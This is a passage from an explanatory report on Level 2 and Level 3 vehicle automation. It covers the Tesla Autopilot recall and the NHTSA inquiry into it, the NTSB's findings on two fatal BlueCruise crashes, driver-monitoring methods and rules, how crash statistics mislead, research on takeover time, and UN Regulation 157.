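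Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. It knew of at least 20 crashes in updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). In the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began just as they had before the update. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

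Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy. The camera test is stronger evidence, because it shows that a driver could defeat part of the improvement with a piece of tape. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026. That figure counts installations, so it doesn't show whether drivers of the updated cars supervise any better.

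### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a more cautious design than the Autopilot that NHTSA investigated. Its hands-free mode works only on selected motorways, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in early 2024 which showed that drivers could still stop supervising.

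On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped at night in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Another car had just swerved around the Honda, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Ford's driver had been following navigation directions to a charging station, and the monitoring camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash.

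| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop, so the driver had to start braking at least 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Only the first of his three glances at the road came before that point, and it lasted 0.4 seconds. By his second glance, he could have avoided the Honda only by swerving.

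Ford's software classified him as attentive throughout. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look at the screen nearly all the time without triggering a warning.

He got two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The second warning came when the car was still more than 250 metres from the Honda, and it seems to have brought his eyes back to the road only briefly.

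The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March. Another Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h when it hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

This driver appeared to be looking straight ahead. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators suspected it was a phone, so they had another driver sit in the same position in the same model and look at a phone at the top of the wheel. Ford's camera consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera, mounted on the steering column, captured his face but not the phone blocking his view.

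The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had warned her for looking away, but Ford's monitoring did not test for impairment. It's therefore impossible to know how much difference better gaze tracking alone would have made. Her speed also mattered, and BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the car's speed-limit function, which itself allowed them to set a speed 20 mph (32 km/h) above the limit.

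Both drivers were also relying on technology that was bad at detecting stationary vehicles. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never registered as moving, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically say so, and a driver used to the car slowing behind moving traffic could easily have expected it to slow for a stopped car too. Ford also told investigators that it did not expect current emergency braking systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at night and at high speed.

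The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the hazard, and it attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It recommended that Ford's driver monitoring in new cars add up short distractions and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also called for BlueCruise to keep emergency braking on and set tighter limits on speeding. NHTSA was running its own BlueCruise investigation at the time, according to Carrier Management (2026).

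Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, had rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, so the weaknesses that investigators found are unlikely to be unique to Ford.

### How cars check on their drivers

A Level 2 car measures signs that usually accompany attention, such as whether the driver has a hand on the wheel or is looking towards the road. Drivers can do either without paying attention, and the car cannot measure whether they understand the traffic.

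| Method | What it detects | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Small turning forces on the wheel | A weight can imitate a hand; a light but genuine grip may not register |
| Touch sensor | Contact with the rim | The driver can hold the wheel and look at a phone |
| Camera | The direction of the head and eyes | A phone in the line of sight looks like the road; the driver may cover the lens or look ahead without thinking |

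Torque sensing is the oldest of these methods and the easiest to fool. Drivers of older Teslas could wedge an orange or a ball into the steering wheel to simulate a hand, according to InsideEVs. Some drivers did not need to cheat because the warnings were so far apart. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

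Driver monitoring can also make the opposite error and annoy careful drivers by treating them as inattentive. Nordhoff (2024) analysed further answers from the 103 Tesla drivers whose accounts of complacency appear in the previous section, in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. Some said that the system had shut off even though they were supervising it. Others had switched it off by accident while trying to apply the right amount of force to the wheel. Drivers who get warnings while watching the road learn that the warnings depend on how they hold the wheel, and may start to treat them as a nuisance.

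Cameras are better because they check the driver's eyes. Most systems then give escalating warnings. In the Mach-E, the first warning comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds, and is usually a message with a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument display, the first warning is only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later. After that, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop.

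Some systems escalate their warnings and end with a lockout, which stops the driver from using the system for a while. A driver who can silence an ordinary warning chime with a glance may do so all day, whereas losing the system for the rest of a long trip is a real penalty. But a lockout also penalizes drivers who are wrongly flagged as inattentive, and it gives the least attentive drivers a stronger reason to cheat, so its effectiveness depends on how well the system measures attention.

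### Whether warnings restore attention

Warnings get drivers to look up, but the Volvo test-track experiment showed that looking isn't always enough, because a driver who sees an obstacle may still expect the car to brake.

Drivers also adapt to the warnings over weeks of use. IIHS researchers followed a small group of people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. According to the NTSB, the drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average. At motorway speed, that is about one every three minutes. Warnings escalated beyond the first step much less often after the first week, so the drivers had learned to respond promptly.

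That could mean they had become more attentive or had learned how long they could ignore the road. The institute concluded that escalating reminders change behaviour quickly but do not guarantee more attentive driving. The study was small and used a system that mainly checked the steering wheel, so drivers of cars with good gaze tracking might adapt differently.

The San Antonio crash suggests how drivers might adapt. That driver's short glances were enough to restart the software's timer. Nobody knows whether he had learned this, and people following a map naturally look back and forth anyway. But if a 0.2-second glance restarts the timer, drivers who use the system daily will get a lot of practice at making such brief glances.

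The automation's design also affects how much drivers look away, regardless of the warnings it gives. The NTSB cites research in which a newer system that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to do considerably more activities unrelated to driving than an older system from the same manufacturer. In a survey of owners of three makes, between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

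One alternative is to let the driver share the steering. If the system yields to light pressure on the wheel and holds the lane a little less precisely, the driver can feel its imperfections and tends to stay more engaged. This approach sacrifices some of the comfort that sells these systems and doesn't work hands-free, but it addresses the cause of inattention, while warnings only respond once the driver's attention has lapsed.

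### Requirements for driver monitoring

The rules vary by region, and the most important differences concern short glances and lockouts.

UN Regulation 171 uses almost the same warning times as the Mach-E. It also requires the car to keep the system off for the rest of the trip if the driver is repeatedly or persistently disengaged. Warnings timed this way will miss the glances seen in San Antonio unless the car also checks that the driver looks at the road for long enough between them. The hands-free amendments of June 2026 make this check more important, because a car that no longer prompts for hands on the wheel depends on its camera.

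China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2, in September 2025 and planned to phase it in from 2027. Under the draft, cars must monitor the driver's hands and gaze, warn a disengaged driver in stages and temporarily block the system for drivers who don't respond. The draft is separate from the Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

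The European Union also requires a distraction warning that works in manual driving. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, goes further for cars that seek its top ratings. The NTSB summarises its criteria:

- The car must warn after three seconds of continuous looking away.
- It must detect when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.
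- It must detect phone use, including a phone held high on the steering wheel.

The second criterion would have identified the San Antonio driver as distracted, since he looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The third matches the Philadelphia crash almost exactly. It is less certain that an extra warning would have saved anyone, because the San Antonio driver had already had two and neither held his attention.

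When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring. The board had asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop one with SAE International. In 2026 it closed those requests and instead recommended that NHTSA require effective monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the decision is up to NHTSA.

### Whether supervised automation reduces crashes

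Even a system that drivers supervise badly could prevent more crashes than it causes. It doesn't get tired, and it keeps its distance and stays in its lane while the driver reaches for a drink. Manufacturers cite figures that appear to show a large benefit. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, against a national average of about one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would make a Tesla on Autopilot nine times as safe as the average American car.

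The comparison is misleading for several reasons, and the largest is probably road type. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets because they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

Suppose, for illustration, that cars crash once per million kilometres on motorways and four times per million on other roads, with or without automation. Manual drivers who do 30 percent of their distance on motorways would average 3.1 crashes per million kilometres (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4). Automation users who do 95 percent of their automated distance on motorways would average 1.15 over that distance. Automation would appear 2.7 times as safe only because more of the automated distance is on motorways.

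Tesla's crash rate and the national average also cover different cars and different kinds of crashes. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking, which works without Autopilot. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national average comes from police reports and includes many milder collisions.

Drivers also choose when to use the system. The people Nordhoff interviewed often described switching it off when they expected it to fail, commonly because of bad weather or heavy traffic. This is good supervision, but it distorts the crash statistics because the hardest kilometres are counted as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This rule covers last-moment takeovers, but it doesn't account for drivers who switch the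 system off earlier, such as when it starts to snow.

Insurance studies avoid some of these problems by comparing cars of the same model with and without the system. In July 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Nissans with the system had some lower crash rates, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have had it on. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

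A null result like this is weak evidence, because insurers and police rarely know whether the system was on. If the kilometres that people drive with automation account for 5 percent of their crashes, a system that prevented half of those would reduce the total by only 2.5 percent. A study could easily miss a change that small, whether it was a benefit or a harm. At least for those Nissan and BMW systems, the findings still rule out a benefit as large as Tesla's figures seem to imply for cars on the road. Nordhoff also describes the benefits beyond those of crash-avoidance systems as unclear.

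Official crash reports can't fill the gap. Since July 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, while nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than 10. The NTSB attributes much of the difference to how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and this was the source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Ranking manufacturers by these reports would therefore mostly reflect how well each company can collect data from its cars.

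A fair comparison would need every manufacturer's mileage with the system on, broken down by road type. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect crash reports and the miles driven with automation engaged. NHTSA's later reporting order covered the crashes but not the mileage, and in 2025 the agency dropped a separate plan to consider requiring cars to record more data about partial automation. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its 2017 request and replaced it with recommendations on crash notification and data recorders, neither of which would provide the mileage.

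## How long people need to take back control

The driver of a Level 3 car may read email until the car sends a takeover request. Whether that is safe depends on how long people take to regain control and how much warning the car can give.

Measured takeover times vary widely. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of this spread comes from which moment researchers counted as the end of the takeover, and much of the rest from how urgent they made the situation.

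### From the alert to the first input

Suppose a car on a motorway sounds its alert while the driver is reading on a tablet. The driver then has to:

1. notice the alert and realise what it means
2. look up at the road
3. put the tablet down, grip the wheel and get a foot near the pedals
4. understand the scene, including the traffic alongside and behind
5. decide whether to brake, steer or simply hold the lane
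6. press the pedal or turn the wheel.

The steps in taking back control overlap, since drivers can put their hands on the wheel while still scanning the road. A camera can time when a driver looks at the road, and a sensor in the steering wheel can time when the driver's hands touch it, but no instrument records when the driver understands the traffic.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover time is usually defined as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". Some researchers end the measurement when the driver shows readiness, for example by putting their hands on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate input, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way. Smaller movements may only be the driver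 steadying the car.

The choice of what to time matters because drivers take roughly the same time to get ready in every situation, but the time they need to decide what to do varies. An experimenter who times only how long drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel could therefore wrongly conclude that a complicated scene makes no difference. Researchers also use the term "takeover time" differently. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses it for the period between the driver's intervention and the collision, whereas most other researchers stop measuring at the intervention.

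The table shows how widely measured takeover times can vary. The times for the eyes and hands come from work Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler published in 2014, and the times for the first input come from an experiment Gold and other colleagues published in 2013. Both studies used the same two time budgets.

| Where the clock stops | Budget of 5 seconds | Budget of 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
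| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate input | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |

With the longer time budget, the measured takeover time is 1.1 seconds shorter if timing ends when drivers put their hands on the wheel rather than when they make their first control input. At 130 km/h, a car travels 40 metres in that time.

### What the driver does with the time

The first deliberate input only begins the manoeuvre, so the driver needs time after it as well. Liang and colleagues call this extra time the buffer:

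$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The participants did a demanding visual task on a tablet or a fixed screen. They had been told that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless they received a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the request sounded. Half the participants were 5 seconds from the crash when they heard it, and the other half were 7 seconds away. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no alert.

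At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in 5 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 79 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within about 2.6 seconds. Participants who braked started after 2.1 seconds on average, which left half a second to spare. With 7 seconds, they had 4.6 seconds to start braking and took 3.1 seconds.

The people who had two more seconds to take over made their first input 0.8 seconds later than the other group, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

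Participants with 5 seconds reacted faster but drove worse. They braked more often, although the middle lane was free, and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This had no consequences because the researchers had kept the middle lane empty, but on a busy road a car could have been in the blind spot.

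The manual drivers manoeuvred much more gently than the people taking over from automation. On average, their strongest acceleration, sideways or in braking, was 2.9 m/s² when they had 5 seconds and 1.8 m/s² when they had 7. The people taking over from automation reached 6.8 and 5.7 m/s², and the difference between these was not statistically significant. People taking over with 7 seconds manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers with 5, although they had more time left when they began. The manual drivers already knew what was around them. These comparisons rest on few people, since the researchers could use data from only 28 of the automated drives and 13 of the manual ones.

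A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because the driver may have acted before understanding the scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Those drivers had still taken over by the usual definition, and may have done so quickly.

### How drivers respond without time pressure

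Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked drivers to resume control at their own pace when no danger was imminent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on whether they have something else to do.

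A driver who takes 26 seconds to take back control when nothing is urgent may still be able to do it in five. They may have finished reading a paragraph and checked the mirrors first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over from their motivation to do so. The longest average they report, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they averaged 0.87 seconds.

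The budget therefore affects how long people take. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies and worked out the average takeover time for each of the four most common budgets. The last column of the table shows the budget minus that average.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 2.0 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.3 s |
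| 7 s | 3.04 s | 4.0 s |

In these figures, each additional second of budget adds nearly half a second to the takeover time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews that put the increase at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The table may overstate the increase if the experiments with longer budgets also differed in other ways. By either estimate, drivers have most of the added time left for the manoeuvre.

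If designers cut the time drivers have to take over from 7 seconds to 4, drivers will respond faster, but they will do so by looking around less before acting. Designers who judge by response times alone could therefore be misled into thinking that 4 seconds is enough.

### What makes drivers slower

Single experiments are too small to show which other factors matter, so Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across all the studies, and combined both approaches in one statistical model. The comparisons within experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

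| What changed | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A long budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | Significant |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | Significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | 1.19 s slower | Few studies |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower | Few studies |
| A visual task with free hands, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower | Significant |
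| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster | Few studies |
| A request instead of no request | 0.58 s faster | Significant |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Significant |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of by display only | 1.41 s faster | Few studies |

Takeover time seems to depend much more on what the driver is holding than on what they are looking at. Someone watching a film on a fixed screen can reach for the wheel at once, whereas someone holding a tablet has to put it down first. Reclined seats presumably cause a similar delay. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator experiment with people woken from sleep, the car raised the backrest from a lying position and gave the driver 30 seconds to take over.

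Mental effort has a less consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues found that demanding mental tasks made no significant difference. Ayoub and colleagues report that in some experiments, drivers under high mental load were slower to steer but not to brake. That would make sense if drivers brake by default but have to judge the next lane before steering.

The evidence on how traffic affects takeover time is conflicting. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues, and a driver who has to look for a gap has more to take in. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes to shorter takeover times. Heavy traffic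 may also hurry people by making a situation look more urgent, in which case the net effect would depend on the scene.

Both analyses found that alerts shorten takeover time, but they also disagree about how much. The newer one associates takeover requests with a 64.7 percent reduction, whereas the older one's 0.58 seconds, shown in the table, is about a fifth of the overall average takeover time.

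Age has no consistent effect. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between young and old drivers when the takeover was urgent. Li and colleagues tested non-urgent takeovers by drivers who were reading when the request came, and measured 3.6 seconds for young drivers and 4.3 for older ones. Perhaps older drivers can hurry when they must but prefer a slower pace when they have a choice, though nobody has shown this directly.

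Many experimenters ask each participant to take over several times, and people are a full second faster on their second attempt. This improvement affects how to read all the other numbers. The owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks between urgent requests, so the first attempt in an experiment is probably closer to what would happen on the road.

### Reading the average of 2.72 seconds

The mean of the 520 averages is 2.72 seconds, and researchers often quote it as the time drivers need. The legal minimum under UN rules is 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 361 metres in 10 seconds. The legal minimum is more than three times the mean, but the mean doesn't show how many drivers would need longer than 10 seconds.

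It is tempting to work this out from the spread of the data. The standard deviation is 1.45 seconds, and the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, fits it better than an ordinary bell curve. The two parameters of such a curve follow from the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1.45^2}{2.72^2}\right) \approx 0.25 \qquad \mu = \ln(2.72) - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \approx 0.88$$

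Ten seconds is then (ln 10 − 0.88) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations above the centre on the log scale. Roughly 0.2 percent of such a distribution lies beyond that point.

The data contain one value above 10 seconds, the 19.79 seconds from the unusual experiment with the 60-second countdown. According to Ayoub and colleagues, no other value exceeds 8.7 seconds. The estimate's agreement with the data is less impressive than it looks, because that one value also inflates the standard deviation. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 1.24 seconds and the estimated share above 10 seconds falls by two thirds, to about 0.07 percent.

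A more serious problem with using the 0.2 percent is that each of the 520 values is an average over a group of people. If nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 12, the data contain only a single value of 3 seconds, which hides the slow driver. The 0.2 percent therefore estimates how often a study's average exceeds 10 seconds, not how many individuals respond that late. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, gave the same warning about their own analysis and added that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so no average can include them.

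The older drivers in the experiment by Li and colleagues averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 that describes variation between individual drivers rather than between averages. The same kind of curve puts about 8 percent of them above 7 seconds and 1.2 percent, or one in 80, above 10. The share above 10 seconds is more than five times the figure from the averages. But the curve is fitted to one group in one experiment, and it is least reliable in the tail.

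Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more between drivers. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. Using a handheld tablet adds 1.33 seconds to the average, so it is likely to delay the slowest drivers by more than that.

### Simulators and real cars

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Another 40 used simulators with a moving platform, and the rest used fixed ones, some of them little more than a desk with screens. Takeover times did not differ significantly between these setups. They averaged 2.67 seconds in the simplest fixed simulators, 2.84 in the other fixed ones, and 2.57 in the moving simulators and real cars together.

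This suggests that a cheap simulator is about as good as an expensive one for measuring takeover time, but all the participants knew they were in an experiment. They probably expected something to happen within the hour, which would make them faster than a commuter. They also knew a simulated crash wouldn't hurt them, which might make them slower or more careless, and it isn't known which effect is larger.

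Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the simulators. Manufacturers' takeovers at the time probably came mostly from trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and who could skip most of the steps that a person using a tablet has to go through. The difference therefore doesn't show that simulators make drivers look slow.

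Cars on the road can also give far less warning than cars in experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. They asked their drivers to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Both times are shorter than the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in any study. A driver who relied on those alerts would have reacted too late, so the cars were safe only if the driver was already supervising.

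### Takeovers that nobody requests

In a supervised car, most takeovers begin without an alert, because the driver sees something they don't like and acts. Wang and Zhou's public dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation disengaged. The cars were fitted with openpilot, a driver assistance system that owners can add to an existing car. In about two thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded.

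Most of these takeovers were unrelated to danger. Drivers often switch the system off to turn or change lanes, or because there is a red light ahead. Wang and Zhou removed such cases, partly by watching the videos, and kept 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following another vehicle.

These events don't yield a takeover time comparable with 2.72 seconds because they have no common starting signal. In an experiment, the clock starts at the takeover request. On the road, the log records when the driver touched the controls and when the system disengaged, but not when the driver first noticed a problem. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how the cars work, since pressing the brake often switches the system off.

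Wang and Zhou compared time to collision before and after the automation disengaged. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5 percent of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

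That sounds as though four out of five takeovers made matters worse, but much of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, so that the time to collision is 6 seconds. If nobody brakes, it falls by one second every second. Wang and Zhou give the general rule for a gap $s$, a closing speed $c$ and a braking rate $b$ relative to the vehicle ahead:

$$\frac{d(\text{TTC})}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

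Time to collision rises only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$, which is 0.83 m/s² in this example. Avoiding the collision takes only half as much, $c^2/(2s)$, or 0.42 m/s². The time to collision can therefore keep falling for a while even when the driver is braking hard enough to prevent a crash. Braking also takes time to build up. The dataset doesn't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, so it can't show whether the drivers made things better or worse.

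The finding shows that the danger often peaks after the driver has intervened. Most takeover studies stop timing at the driver's first input, so they miss that period. A car that withdraws all its help when the driver first touches the brake does so when the driver may need it most. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the gap while the driver's braking develops.

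Most of the takeovers were not very urgent. The median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after it. But Wang and Zhou also examined 749 cases they had identified as critical, and 323 of these involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of those 323 cases, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 percent, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. Wang and Zhou don't attribute this to a particular sensor or controller, but it resembles the stalled lorry scenario.

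The drivers in ADAS-TO are not a random sample. They chose to install openpilot or to share their recordings, and some contributed far more than others. They are probably more interested in automation than most owners, and may supervise it differently. The clips were also classified imperfectly, since a blind second review of 325 clips agreed with the first in 79 percent of cases. Most importantly, the dataset contains only takeovers. It omits drivers who should have intervened and didn't, so it cannot measure automation complacency.

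### Choosing a time budget

For takeovers on request, the designer has to decide how early the alert should sound. Liang and colleagues review studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. After subtracting the takeover times, which average 2.65 seconds, they calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds. Together, the two averages come to 8.65 seconds, or 312 metres at 130 km/h. On these figures, a driver needs more than twice as long for the manoeuvre as for the takeover.

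The recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem. In 8 of the 11 studies, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. For example, researchers who compared 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, and others who compared 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds recommended 15. These results show that the shorter budgets were too short, but not when extra time stops helping. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10, though they were looking for efficiency as well as safety.

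A time budget can also be too long. If a request comes so early that the driver sees no reason for it, they may take it for a false alarm and go back to their screen. Liang and colleagues therefore sketch the relationship as an upside-down U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly decline. Their sketch is qualitative and not based on measurements. The best budget may also differ between people, since elderly participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

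If drivers and situations vary this much, a fixed time budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. An adaptive budget would predict how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation, then add a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined how large that buffer should be. In a fixed simulator, 57 people each completed nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. The budget was always 7 seconds. Nobody crashed, but most people wanted more time. Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the smoothest driving and the highest satisfaction.

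However, the researchers didn't assign the buffers. Every driver had a budget of 7 seconds, so only those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. These drivers may have been more skilled or have had an easier situation, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a long buffer from the benefit of being a quick driver. Separating them would require giving similar drivers different budgets.

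From the participants' stated preferences, the researchers derived a simple rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is at most 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. As a result, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds gets a budget of 8.40 seconds, which is less than the 9.25 seconds given to a driver with a predicted time of 2.9. The rule matched participants' preferences with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. But these were the same people whose answers had produced the rule, they had generally wanted more than 7 seconds anyway, and none of them had tried an adaptive budget.

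Takeover time is also difficult to predict. Ayoub and colleagues describe an earlier model, built on 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments, that had a typical error of 0.81 seconds and explained 43 percent of the variation. A buffer of several seconds easily covers an error of that size. Problems are more likely to come from the rare driver who takes far longer than predicted, for example because they have fallen asleep.

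Even a perfect prediction of how long the driver needs helps only if the car can determine early enough that it will need the driver. It can anticipate the end of a motorway minutes ahead, but it can't detect a crash hidden behind a lorry until the crash comes into view of its sensors. The car can still give the driver more time by starting to brake gently when it sends the takeover request. Covering 361 metres takes 10 seconds at 130 km/h and 20 seconds at 65 km/h.

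Designers can also try to shorten the takeover. Ayoub and colleagues report that people take over faster when using a mounted device than when holding one. If drivers watched films on a built-in screen that went blank when the takeover request sounded, they would have nothing to put down and would be less tempted to keep watching. This might save the slowest drivers more time than accurately predicting how long they will take.

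## Takeover on request in rules and production cars

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a Level 3 car must hand back control and how long it must normally wait for the driver to respond. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited speed to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

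The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the first four supplements to the 2023 version do not change the takeover timings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists further changes concerning safety management and the information that authorities receive. These are due for a vote in March 2027.

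### From the availability check to the stop

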